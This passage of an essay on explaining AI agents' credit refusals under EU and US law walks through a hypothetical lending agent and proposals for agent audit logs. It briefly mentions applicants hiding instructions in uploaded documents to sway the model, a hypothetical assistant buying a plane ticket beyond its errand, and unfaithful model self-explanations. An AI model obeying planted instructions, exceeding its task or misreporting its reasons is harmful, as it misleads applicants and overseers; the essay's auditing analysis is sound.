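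A 2023 Court of Justice judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA weakens that defence. The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, perform or end a contract. Dun & Bradstreet owed CK an explanation even though it had not refused her anything itself.

An agent produces many intermediate results of this sort. If a failed identity check at step 2 ended the application without human review, that step would probably meet all four conditions. If the lender routinely refused people with high fraud scores, the score at step 7 would be a decision by the fraud detection company, and an applicant could ask that company for an explanation. The argument is weaker in this case because the score did not stop the application.

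The draft refusal at step 10 is the best candidate, because the reviewer had no reason to doubt it. If reviewers approve nearly every draft, the lender draws strongly on the agent's output. But SCHUFA involved two separate companies, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to a draft that an agent passes to an employee of the same lender. The log could provide evidence either way by showing how often reviewers reject drafts, how long they spend on each one and what was on their screens.

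Courts have questioned this kind of approval before. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, whose software made many automated decisions about them. It found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber deactivated some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. The drivers' situation also shows why judging each automated decision separately can miss their combined effect. Losing one ride costs a driver little, but the pattern of thousands of allocations determines the driver's income, and an agent's small choices can add up in the same way.

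The search at step 5 does not fit the four conditions well. It concerned the lender's rules and could have returned the same outdated policy for any applicant, so it is hard to call it a decision about a person, even though it caused the refusal. If the lender had to explain only the step that counts as the decision, it could describe step 10 accurately and leave out the cause of the refusal. The Court's standard prevents this because it covers the procedure actually applied, which includes the search that supplied the limit.

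### Rights under the AI Act and consumer credit law

Two other EU laws give people a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive covers assessments of whether someone can afford a loan.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
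|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller | The lender | The deployer |
| Role of automation | At least decisions based solely on automated processing | Any assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | Any decision based on a high-risk system's output |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The directive applies to consumer credit generally | Legal or similarly significant, and in the person's view harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
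| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring at all, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, use a loan applicant to illustrate Article 86, though they say the applicant has the right only under certain circumstances. Górski is probably right about most of what the lending agent's applicant needs. But because of the words "to the extent", Article 86 could still apply if the directive turned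 out not to require an explanation of the agent's role.

The directive helps applicants mainly because a lender can't avoid it by having a reviewer click "approve". It also gives consumers a right to express their point of view. Its wording about logic, significance and effects closely follows the GDPR, so courts may well use the Dun & Bradstreet standard to interpret it, although the judgment does not say so. Article 86 matters more in fields such as hiring, which consumer credit law does not cover. If a manager rejects a candidate after an AI system has ranked the applications, the decision may fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

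The right to an explanation in Article 86 formally exists already, but in practice it begins on 2 December 2027. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general starting date, and none of the exceptions names Article 86. The European Union's amending law of July 2026 left Article 86 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. According to a 2025 working document of the Council of the European Union, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. Even after December 2027, the exemption for systems already on the market covers deployers as well as providers, so people affected by an older, unchanged system may have no claim under Article 86.

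In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make automated decisions easier to justify. The proposal is in the part of the Digital Omnibus package that legislators have not yet adopted. In its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the consultancy usd expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

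### Explanation and justification

Górski argues that even correct technical explanations are the wrong kind to give consumers. The argument depends on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. People expect a judge to defend a ruling with facts, legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not to describe the brain activity and passing thoughts that led to it. A judge who relies on an expert witness must also do more than report the expert's conclusion, and Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that relies on a credit score.

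Common explanation tools assign a weight to each piece of input, for example by attributing 40% of a refusal to the applicant's age. Górski cites experiments in which lawyers were unsure how to interpret the output of such tools, including text with the influential passages highlighted. Overall weights can also mislead, because income might carry half the weight across all of a bank's decisions while an old missed payment settled one particular case. Górski reports that the Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian court nevertheless held that companies need to disclose only the overall weights. That position is hard to maintain after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which gives people a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and the result in their own case.

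The weakness of Górski's proposal is that a good justification can be unrelated to how the decision was made. This may be tolerable with a judge, since an appeal court can test the stated reasons against the law. But a lender could search a refused applicant's credit file, find a late payment from three years ago and write a persuasive letter about it. The letter might justify the refusal, but it would not describe the principles actually applied. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit their errors. The risk of an unrelated justification is especially high in that case, because a model given a refusal and a credit file can nearly always produce a plausible reason.

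In the lending case, though, asking for a justification would help. If the lender wrote only "too much debt", it would not meet Górski's standard, because it would not have named the rule. If it cited the clause and its 40% limit, the applicant could compare them with the lender's current terms, and an employee might notice that the clause no longer existed. The log is needed to identify the rule the agent used, and having to justify the decision then forces the lender to show that the rule was valid.

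### What a counterfactual explanation can and cannot show

The Court's suggestion about different personal data describes a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. The lending agent's ratio test makes this easy to calculate. Under a 40% limit, an income of €3,000 allows debt payments of €1,200 a month, so the applicant's existing payments of €1,260 were €60 too high. An income of €3,150 would have supported them.

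Applicants tend to read more into such statements than they contain. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account. A bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000, and she plans to save the money over two years. But the bank's model may treat her differently at 34. She also assumes that a balance above $14,000 would be at least as good, which may not be true of a complex model.

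Günther and colleagues state these assumptions formally. Let f(x) be the model's score for an applicant with characteristics x, and let t be the threshold for approval. A counterfactual x_C is stable if there are lower and upper limits l and u around it such that

f(x) ≥ t for every x with l < x < u.

The first condition is that the advice still works if the applicant ends up near the suggested point instead of exactly on it. The second is that the same change would also help similar applicants. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual that meets neither condition provides no reliable information about how the model behaves. They propose an "explanation card" that states the limits of the advice. In their example, which uses historical German credit data, the advice on the card is to save 100 marks, with a note that it holds for any larger sum but may fail if the applicant opens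 a checking account or changes jobs.

The ratio test alone is stable, since any payment below €1,200 passes at the same income. The whole agent is harder to describe, because a new payslip might change the fraud score and a differently worded search might retrieve another policy. Günther and colleagues' method assumes that the provider can examine a model that takes a fixed table of characteristics. A lender using an agent would instead have to run many altered applications and observe the results.

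Even a stable counterfactual can mislead if it changes the wrong fact. "You would have passed with debt payments €60 lower" is true of the ratio test as the agent ran it and appears to be what the Court suggested, but the debts were not the problem. The useful counterfactual changes the policy and keeps the personal data the same.

### An explanation for the lending agent's applicant

Suppose the applicant asks for an explanation and the lender checks the log before replying. It could write:

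> We refused your loan because your monthly debt payments (€1,260) were 42% of your monthly income (€3,000). An AI system took these figures from your credit file and payslips and compared the result with a limit of 40%. One of our employees approved the refusal. The 40% limit came from a policy we had already withdrawn. The correct limit was 45%, so your debts were not a valid reason to refuse you, and you do not need to reduce them. We also obtained a fraud score for you, but it was not a reason for the refusal. We have tested your application again with the correct limit, and the system recommended approval. An employee will now reconsider your application. You can send us comments, ask for a copy of your data and correct anything that is wrong.

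The letter leaves out most of the twelve steps, and the log alone could not support all of it.

| Part of the letter | Where the lender finds it |
|---|---|
| Income, debts and the ratio of 42% | Log, steps 3, 4 and 8 |
| The 40% limit and the policy it came from | Log, step 5, if it holds the policy text or version number |
| The correct limit of 45% | The lender's policy register |
| The employee's approval | Log, step 11 |
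| The fraud score was not a reason | The log shows the score; a test with a different score is needed to see whether it mattered |
| The application passes the debt test at 45% | Arithmetic |
| The system recommends approval at 45% | A new run with the current policy |

The sentence about the fraud score needs the most care. The log shows that the score arrived before the agent drafted its refusal, but the draft does not mention it. That omission does not prove that the score had no influence, because a model's account of its own reasons may not be faithful. The lender could run the application several times with a low score and several times with a high one, with everything else unchanged. If the outcomes differed, the lender would have to rewrite the sentence.

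A single approval at the 45% limit is weak support for telling the applicant what the system recommends, because the agent's recommendation may vary from run to run. If the agent approved the application in six runs out of ten, the lender could still truthfully say that the debts were within its limit, but not that the outdated policy was the only thing that prevented the loan.

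## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A lender in the United States could send the lending agent's applicant a much shorter letter, because it has to give only the principal reasons for refusing credit, while European companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules.

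### What a refusal notice must contain

Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must be in writing. Under the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the lender can give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they may ask for them. The applicant then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender that gives reasons only on request may therefore have to explain a refusal up to three months later, using whatever records it still has.

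Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or policies, or scored too low on its credit scoring system.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, states in its official commentary on the regulation (*Comment for 1002.9*) that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This wording comes from the commentary, although Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, whose work on identity checks appears below, attribute it to the regulation itself. How a lender made its decision determines where it has to look for its reasons.

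| How the lender decided | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| A scoring system | Only the factors the system scored, without leaving out any principal one |
| A person's judgement | The factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed |
| Scoring and judgement combined | The stage the applicant failed, or both stages if the score was borderline and a person then refused |
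| An automatic refusal | The specific factor that triggered it, such as a bankruptcy |

A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must disclose a real reason even if it looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car.

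The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender to disclose that it relied on information from a credit report. The lender must still give its reasons for refusing credit, even if it makes this disclosure and lists the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score.

### The lending agent's principal reason

The commentary has no category for agents. The lending agent does more than score applications, and its reviewer exercised little judgment. The agent's debt limit works most like an automatic refusal, because any debt ratio above the limit leads to a refusal unless the agent finds an exception.

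The twelve steps show one principal reason for the refusal, a debt-to-income ratio of 42%, calculated at step 8 from the debts and income in steps 3 and 4. Steps 1 and 2 supply no reason because the application was complete and the identity check succeeded. The search at step 9 found no exception, which explains why the agent did not disregard the ratio but is not a fact about the applicant. At step 11 the reviewer saw the same ratio and approved the draft. If the reviewer had refused because of something else on the screen, the notice would have to include that too.

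The fraud score from step 7 is not a reason for the refusal as long as it had no influence on the decision. If it had contributed, "your fraud score was too high" would be close to the kind of answer that Regulation B rules out. The lender would need the factors behind the score, but the log contains only the number.

An honest notice could therefore read, "We refused your application because of your ratio of debt to income." It would match the log, the arithmetic would be right and the reviewer would confirm it. But the lender's policy allowed a ratio of up to 45%, so the lender would be telling the applicant that it refused the loan because of an acceptable ratio. A fuller version, "your debts are too high for our lending policy", would be false.

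Whether the short version breaks the law is less clear. The lender could argue that the agent did consider the ratio, which is all the commentary requires. An applicant could reply that a ratio within the lender's own limit cannot be a principal reason for refusing a loan. The lender's argument fits the wording better, which is a weakness in the American duty. Because the notice need not mention the 40% limit, the applicant has nothing to compare with the lender's current terms, and anyone checking the notice against the log would find that they agree.

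### The withdrawn circular and the Earnest settlement

The CFPB used to have specific guidance for lenders that use AI. Regulation B includes sample forms with a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders not to rely on that checklist if the listed reasons did not specifically and accurately describe their real ones. According to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, the agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, as part of a mass withdrawal of guidance issued since 2011 that it announced in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2025). America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

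The withdrawal did not change lenders' duties to applicants. The circular interpreted a duty that is still in Regulation B, and the commentary still requires lenders to be accurate about the factors they considered. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, report that it left the notice duty unchanged. The amendments removed the "effects test", which had allowed challenges to lending practices because of their unequal results.

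States can also act against inaccurate notices. The student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement that the state's Attorney General announced on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025). Most of the allegations concerned discrimination, but some concerned refusal notices. The state relied on its own consumer protection law and treated breaches of ECOA and Regulation B as breaches of that law.

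*Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with Earnest, describes two ways in which notices went wrong. When employees refused an applicant, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used educational data, such as the rank of an applicant's school, but some versions of the menu did not include all of these factors. If the real reason was missing, employees picked another one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the application without being able to see how it had reached its result.

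Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. The case involved scoring models and human underwriters, not agents. Still, anyone trying to explain an agent's refusal from an incomplete log would be in a similar position to the employee.

The settlement requires much more detailed records than Regulation B's notice rules do. Earnest must document every underwriting decision and keep those records for four years. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction, and the outcome. It must also be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every notice, and have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models. A lender that relied on a large language model would probably struggle to meet the last requirement.

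The settlement also requires Earnest to keep an inventory of its "knockout rules", the criteria that lead to an automatic refusal, with their thresholds and the periods in which each rule was in use. Such an inventory would have shown that the lending agent applied the 40% limit after it had expired. The settlement binds only Earnest, so other lenders can treat it only as a guide to what one state considers adequate.

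### Why records of model calls were not enough

Guda and colleagues describe a company's attempt to meet these duties with agents. The agents performed know-your-customer checks, which confirm applicants' identities, for an American consumer credit product. A coordinating agent directed four others, which verified identity documents, fetched credit bureau data, checked which bank payment policy applied and decided whether an applicant needed extra verification. The coordinating agent then recommended passing the applicant, rejecting them or referring them to a person.

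Before the company introduced agents, employees and rule-based software handled about 100 cases a day. The employees worked in several systems and left unstructured notes, so the company could reconstruct the reasons for only some recommendations. Agents seemed likely to improve this, since software can log everything it does.

With a single model, recording the model call would have been enough, because the prompt, supporting documents and settings contain everything that went into the decision. In a chain of agents, the last call contains only what the earlier agents passed on. For example, if the lending agent's log held only the call that drafted the refusal at step 10, it would probably show a limit of 40% but not which document it came from.

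Guda and colleagues therefore made the messages between agents the main unit of evidence. Each message records what one agent handed to the next, so an auditor can follow a fact from the document to the recommendation. The messages also help identify which agent introduced a factor, which becomes unclear when a coordinating agent delegates part of its work.

The messages show which facts reached the deciding agent, but not how much weight each one carried. This hardly matters when the agent applies a single debt limit. But if it weighs ten facts together, the lender has to know which ones were the principal reasons in order to write the notice, and even a complete set of messages might not show that.

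### Five rules for a running agent

From this experience, Guda and colleagues derive five rules that software should enforce while the agents work. The table applies them to the lending agent.

| Rule | What it requires | For the lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Case-bound continuity | Every tool call, policy search, model call and decision carries the same case number, with no gaps in the sequence | All twelve events carry the application's number, including those of the fraud agent |
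| Least-privilege tool access | An agent can use only the tools approved for its role and task | The agent can read a credit file but cannot edit the policy store |
| Current-policy grounding | Every action that depends on a policy uses the approved version in force at that time | Step 5 can return only the 45% policy |
| Inference-boundary redaction | The model receives selected fields, with no raw documents or personal data | The model sees an income of €3,000 but not the payslips |
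| Decision-evidence reconstruction | The case number alone is enough to recover the tools, policy, redactions and factors behind a decision, in a form suitable for a consumer | The application's number leads to the ratio, the limit and the policy version |

The rule on tools came from an audit finding. The company had given its agents broad service accounts because its access system was designed for human employees with job descriptions. Nobody had misused the extra permissions, but the auditors objected because the company could not justify them.

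To enforce the policy rule, the software first discards every policy that nobody has approved, then every policy outside its effective dates. It picks the highest remaining version, checks a digital fingerprint to confirm that the text is intact, and records which version it used. If no policy remains, a person takes over the case. This is stricter than using a search tool to find the closest text, and it would have excluded the lending agent's 40% policy if someone had given that policy an expiry date.

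Redaction protects personal data and makes it harder, though not impossible, for an applicant to pass hidden instructions to the model in an uploaded document. An instruction hidden in a permitted field could change the outcome, and the lender would then send a notice listing factors that did not decide the case. Guda and colleagues argue that an audit can catch this if the outcome conflicts with the policy, but their check would miss an altered outcome that fits the policy.

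#### What the reconstruction theorem proves

Before the company saves a decision, a final check collects all the events for that case and returns one of three results: complete, incomplete or failed. Guda and colleagues prove that, for a case c,

the check returns "complete" ⇔ C₁(c) ∧ C₂(c) ∧ C₃(c) ∧ C₄(c) ∧ C₅(c),

where C₁ to C₅ are the five rules. In plain words, the check passes every case that follows all five rules and stops every case that breaks one. It needs only the case number to do so. A case that does not pass goes to a person, so no applicant receives an automatic refusal that the company cannot reconstruct.

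The theorem depends on five main assumptions:

- Every tool call and model call passes through the controls. A script that contacts a credit bureau directly would leave no event to check.
- Every event includes all the fields that the rules refer to.
- The information used for checking is correct, including the list of permissions, the status of each policy and the detection of personal data.
- The software that removes personal data runs in a location where the company may process that data.
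- The log is tamper-evident and nobody can delete or rewrite its events.

The check tests more or less the same conditions that define compliance, so the proof is less impressive than the word "theorem" may suggest. It is useful mainly because it makes its assumptions explicit, especially the important one about missing fields. Guda and colleagues acknowledge that if an event lacks a field, the reconstruction rule may appear satisfied even though there was nothing to test. In the three-valued scheme of Nian and colleagues, the same gap would make the result undecidable, which is safer.

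The theorem also does not show that a decision was right. If the lender's policy store still listed the 40% limit as approved and in force, the lending agent's refusal would pass the check and the company's record of it would be complete, even though the refusal was a mistake.

### What worked and what failed

About four in five cases reached a decision the same day, compared with a median of two to three days for the old process. The rest went to human reviewers, who finished within a week. Guda and colleagues do not give a median for those cases, so some of these applicants may have waited longer than under the old process. Once every tool call carried a case number, internal auditors could reconstruct the full series of calls for any case. Internal reviews found the records good enough to support refusal notices.

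In one failure, the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy reached the system, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents followed the old policy and kept putting these customers through the extra check. Internal auditors noticed the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues report no wrongful refusals, but they suggest that the needless checks could raise concerns under the law on unfair practices.

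This resembles the lending agent's fault, except that here the software still listed the old policy as approved, so a rule that accepts only approved policies would not have helped. Guda and colleagues propose giving priority to the effective dates set by the compliance team and sending affected cases to a person when a newer version is waiting for approval. Their demonstration of this remedy uses only synthetic data. They also leave unclear how the approval step relates to the failure, because they describe it both as the cause and as part of the repair that followed.

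The second failure was in the tool logs, which were detailed enough for debugging but lacked case numbers. An auditor who started from a refusal could not reliably find the searches and checks behind it. The company had to change every tool to accept a case number and retest each one, because a logging system added later cannot recover a case number that the tool never received. Guda and colleagues conclude that developers need to plan for audits when they design a tool.

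The third problem, unrelated to logs, was that applicants needed both a working phone number and a working e-mail address for security checks, and roughly one in nine had only one of them. These people never entered the automated process, however creditworthy they were. The four-in-five figure covers only admitted cases, so about 71% of all applicants (8/9 × 4/5) received a same-day decision. A record organised by case number is also likely to miss anyone who never becomes a case. Guda and colleagues found no rule that settles what a lender owes these applicants.

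All of this comes from consultants describing one deployment they worked on. The operational and audit records are confidential, the main figures are approximate, and the paper does not compare how often the old and new processes made mistakes. Its public software implements the five rules but runs on invented applicants, so it cannot confirm the production results. Favourable internal reviews are weaker evidence than a regulator's examination. The reported failures are easier to believe than the successes, since the consultants had little reason to invent them and the problem with case numbers follows from the way the tools were built. It is unknown how common such failures are at other lenders.

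### What bank supervisors expect

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers how American banks develop, test, monitor and document models. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and it replaced the main guidance from 2011. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

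A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank uses the lending agent, the guidance does not cover the agent itself, but it would cover an ordinary statistical model that the agent called, such as one that calculates a credit score. The guidance also does not cover the debt ratio at step 8, because simple arithmetic does not count as a model.

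The excluded systems are still subject to supervision. Under the same footnote, banks are to use their own risk management to decide which controls these systems need. The guidance is not enforceable, but regulators can act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin announced plans to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

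In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap by publishing a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic systems, including those used for credit decisions. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. OCC (2026) advises examiners to consider the possible consequences of a failure before the sophistication of the technology, so a simple agent that can move money may need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. One of the framework's sixteen components is "Documentation & Auditability". According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements, and using AI does not change a bank's existing legal obligations.

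Reuters reported in June that regulators had begun to bring up AI in routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

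Regulation B's notice duty applies to banks and other lenders, whichever of these documents covers the agent. An examiner who cannot rely on SR 26-2 can still ask the lender to show that its refusal notice gave the real reason.

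## Proposals for what agents should record

Neither EU nor American law lists the fields an agent must log for a credit decision, so an examiner can check a lender's stated reasons only against what the agent's designers chose to record. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes the resulting formats as ad hoc, because each system architect interprets the regulation and designs a format independently. Since 2023, AI companies, researchers and governments have proposed lists of what agents should record, some for the people who use agents and others for auditors.

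### Early proposals

OpenAI published one of the first proposals, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, in 2023. In it, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user asking an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have decided not to let it shop, and the airline could have insisted on human consent. Since each of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

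"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" recommends seven practices, three of which depend on records: making the agent's activity legible to people, monitoring it automatically, and being able to attribute its actions to someone. The paper also suggests a ledger of actions, so the user can check what the agent did without slowing it down by approving each step. It defines the user as whoever gives the agent its task. If a lender used an agent to assess loan applications, the ledger would therefore go to the lender, and the applicant would not see it.

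*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) gives more attention to effects that a single user might never notice, such as interactions between several agents and harms that appear late or affect many people slightly. It assesses three measures:

- Agent identifiers show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Unlike a watermark in a text or image, an identifier also covers the agent's use of tools and outside services.
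- Real-time monitoring checks the agent's behaviour while it works.
- Activity logs keep a record for later investigation.

Versions of each measure differ in how much they reveal and how much they intrude on people's privacy. A log containing only the names of the lending agent's tools would disclose almost nothing about the applicant, but it would also hide the fault at step 5. The paper distinguishes visibility from explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output. Good visibility would show that the agent received a 40% limit, but not why the search tool had ranked that policy first.

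*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents have an advantage over human staff because their designers can make them record their own activities automatically. A loan officer who consulted an old policy binder might leave no evidence of it, whereas software can log every search. But the paper also describes agents as black boxes, and they act too fast and in too many places for traditional monitoring.

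### The two Singapore documents

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles. One of them, auditability, requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards.

The recommended log contains the agent's inputs, its tool calls with their parameters, and the outputs and outcomes. It also contains "reasoning traces", which cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. For the lending agent, the log would include the text of the 40% policy and some account of how the agent used it.

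The agent's developer has to build this logging and an interface where users can inspect what the agent did for them. The deployer adapts the logging to its own use of the agent, protects the records and sets up alerts. In the lending case, the software company would capture the search results, and the lender could set up an alert for whenever a search returned a withdrawn policy. If the lender also runs the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates the agents), it has to connect its own log to the fraud company's, but the principle gives it no power to make the fraud company share its records.

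Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has also published guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which focuses more on responsibility than on what a log should contain. It is for organisations that build or buy agents. IMDA released it in January and an updated version in May, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* explains that the framework advises organisations to tie each agent to a person or department that authorises its actions. This would help an investigator find out who let the lending agent read credit files. The legal news site Mondaq reports that the framework also recommends logging an agent's planning and reasoning so that people can verify them.

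IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent in a large organisation. It recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and advises organisations to audit regularly whether their human oversight still works. Step 11 of the lending example is such a checkpoint. An audit might find that the reviewer approves every draft within seconds, which would be good evidence of a general problem but would not prove that the reviewer ignored this application.

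### The interaction-trace schema

Auditing reviewers requires records of what they do, but most logs focus on the machine. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that this is a serious omission because many important failures come from how people and AI systems share work. For example, nobody may be sure what the system's role is, or the person assigned to oversee it may not actually do so. A log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors can look normal during such failures.

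The paper proposes a minimum schema, or standard set of fields, with six kinds of information, and illustrates it with an invented hiring workflow. Another hypothetical hiring case shows what the fields might contain. A company receives 400 applications and tells its recruiters that its new AI system only ranks them. The recruiters have time to read the top 40. One recruiter notices that the system has misread two foreign degrees and corrects the ranking, and then a manager chooses whom to hire.

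| Field | What it might contain in this case |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions: when the power to decide passes from one party to another | For the bottom 360 applicants, the power to reject passes from the recruiters to the system |
| Declared and observed role of the system | Declared: it sorts applications. Observed: it rejects nine in ten |
| Oversight checkpoints | A recruiter reviews the top 40, but nobody reviews the other 360 |
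| Repair episodes: when someone notices and fixes a misunderstanding | The recruiter corrects two misread degrees |
| Grounding signals: whether people and the system are working from the same facts | The degree on the CV differs from the one the system recorded |
| Final decision ownership | The manager is responsible for the hires, and the company has to name someone responsible for the 360 rejections |

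An ordinary log of the same events would show 400 applications, one ranking and no errors. The last field is probably the most useful to a rejected applicant, because it requires the company to decide in advance who is responsible for a rejection that no person made.

The paper's other example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case about an airline chatbot that wrongly said passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The Canadian tribunal that heard the case said the airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. A log that named the owner of each decision would have made the airline's argument harder to raise.

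The practical case for the schema is stronger than the legal one. The paper calls ordinary logs "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI do together, but this is its own interpretation of Article 12, which mentions none of the six fields. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* considers Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, a stronger basis for requiring more detailed records, because a bare log may be useless as evidence of oversight.

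*AIReg-Bench* (2025), a compliance benchmark for which legal experts assessed system documentation, gives some support to a broad reading of Article 12. The experts' main criticism under that article was that the systems often failed to log intermediate steps in their decisions. A language model summarised the experts' comments, so this is only a rough guide to their views. The criticism also concerns the AI's own steps, which are only part of what the interaction-trace schema covers.

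*Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, would require audits of an agent's interactions with people, such as prompts and approvals, and with other software. Auditors would need to link the two kinds of interaction because an agent's own decisions can change its permissions during a run.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives a 15-entry sample log for a customer's refund. An agent asks an employee, Alice, whether to offer a refund or a replacement, and then drafts a reply. Alice changes the tone and the amount of credit, two colleagues vote to authorise the credit, and a second agent issues it. Alice's changes are good evidence that she considered the draft. If she had approved it unchanged, the log would probably look the same whether or not she had read it.

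Other schemes have this weakness too. According to *Agentic process evidence*, the software security organisation OWASP asks for logs that show who approved an action, when, with what parameters and with what outcome. *Traccia* (2026), a logging platform, stores the reviewer's identity, decision and comments. It presents linking the automated decision to its approver as a way to implement Article 14, but a name and a decision do not show what the person examined.

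### Whether to keep the reasoning text

Both Singapore documents recommend recording an agent's reasoning. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) likewise argues that an audit trail should show why an agent acted as well as what it did. Such a record would draw on the agent's reasoning text, and whether to store that text is one of the main disagreements about agent logs.

Supporters of recording the agent's reasoning text can point out that it may contain facts that appear nowhere else. Suppose the search at step 5 had returned both the 40% policy and the 45% policy. The log of tool calls would show two documents and then a comparison with the 40% limit. The reasoning text might show that the agent had noticed the conflict and preferred the older policy because it was more detailed. It might also show that the agent had considered asking an employee which policy applied and decided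 against it. The lender would need to know this to improve the agent's instructions, but the log of tool calls would not show it because the agent never asked the question.

The lender also cannot recover the text later, since running the agent again may produce different reasoning. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft format for records of agents' conversations, argues that the people responsible for an agent need to be able to examine its reasoning afterwards because they may have to show that it followed their policies.

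Opponents can reply that this instability makes the text poor evidence. If two runs produce the same refusal with different stated reasons, it is hard to tell which reason, if either, was the real one. A fluent explanation could also lead an investigator to stop looking.

The text can also be long and private. *Governing AI Agents* quotes Shavit and colleagues' remark that agents may produce thousands of words per action. At 2,000 words a step, the lending agent would write 24,000 words about one application. These might include speculation that illness caused a gap in the applicant's payslips. The lender never needed this information and would now have to protect it. The Singapore Consensus notes Google's warning that logs can become targets for attackers because they contain sensitive inputs.

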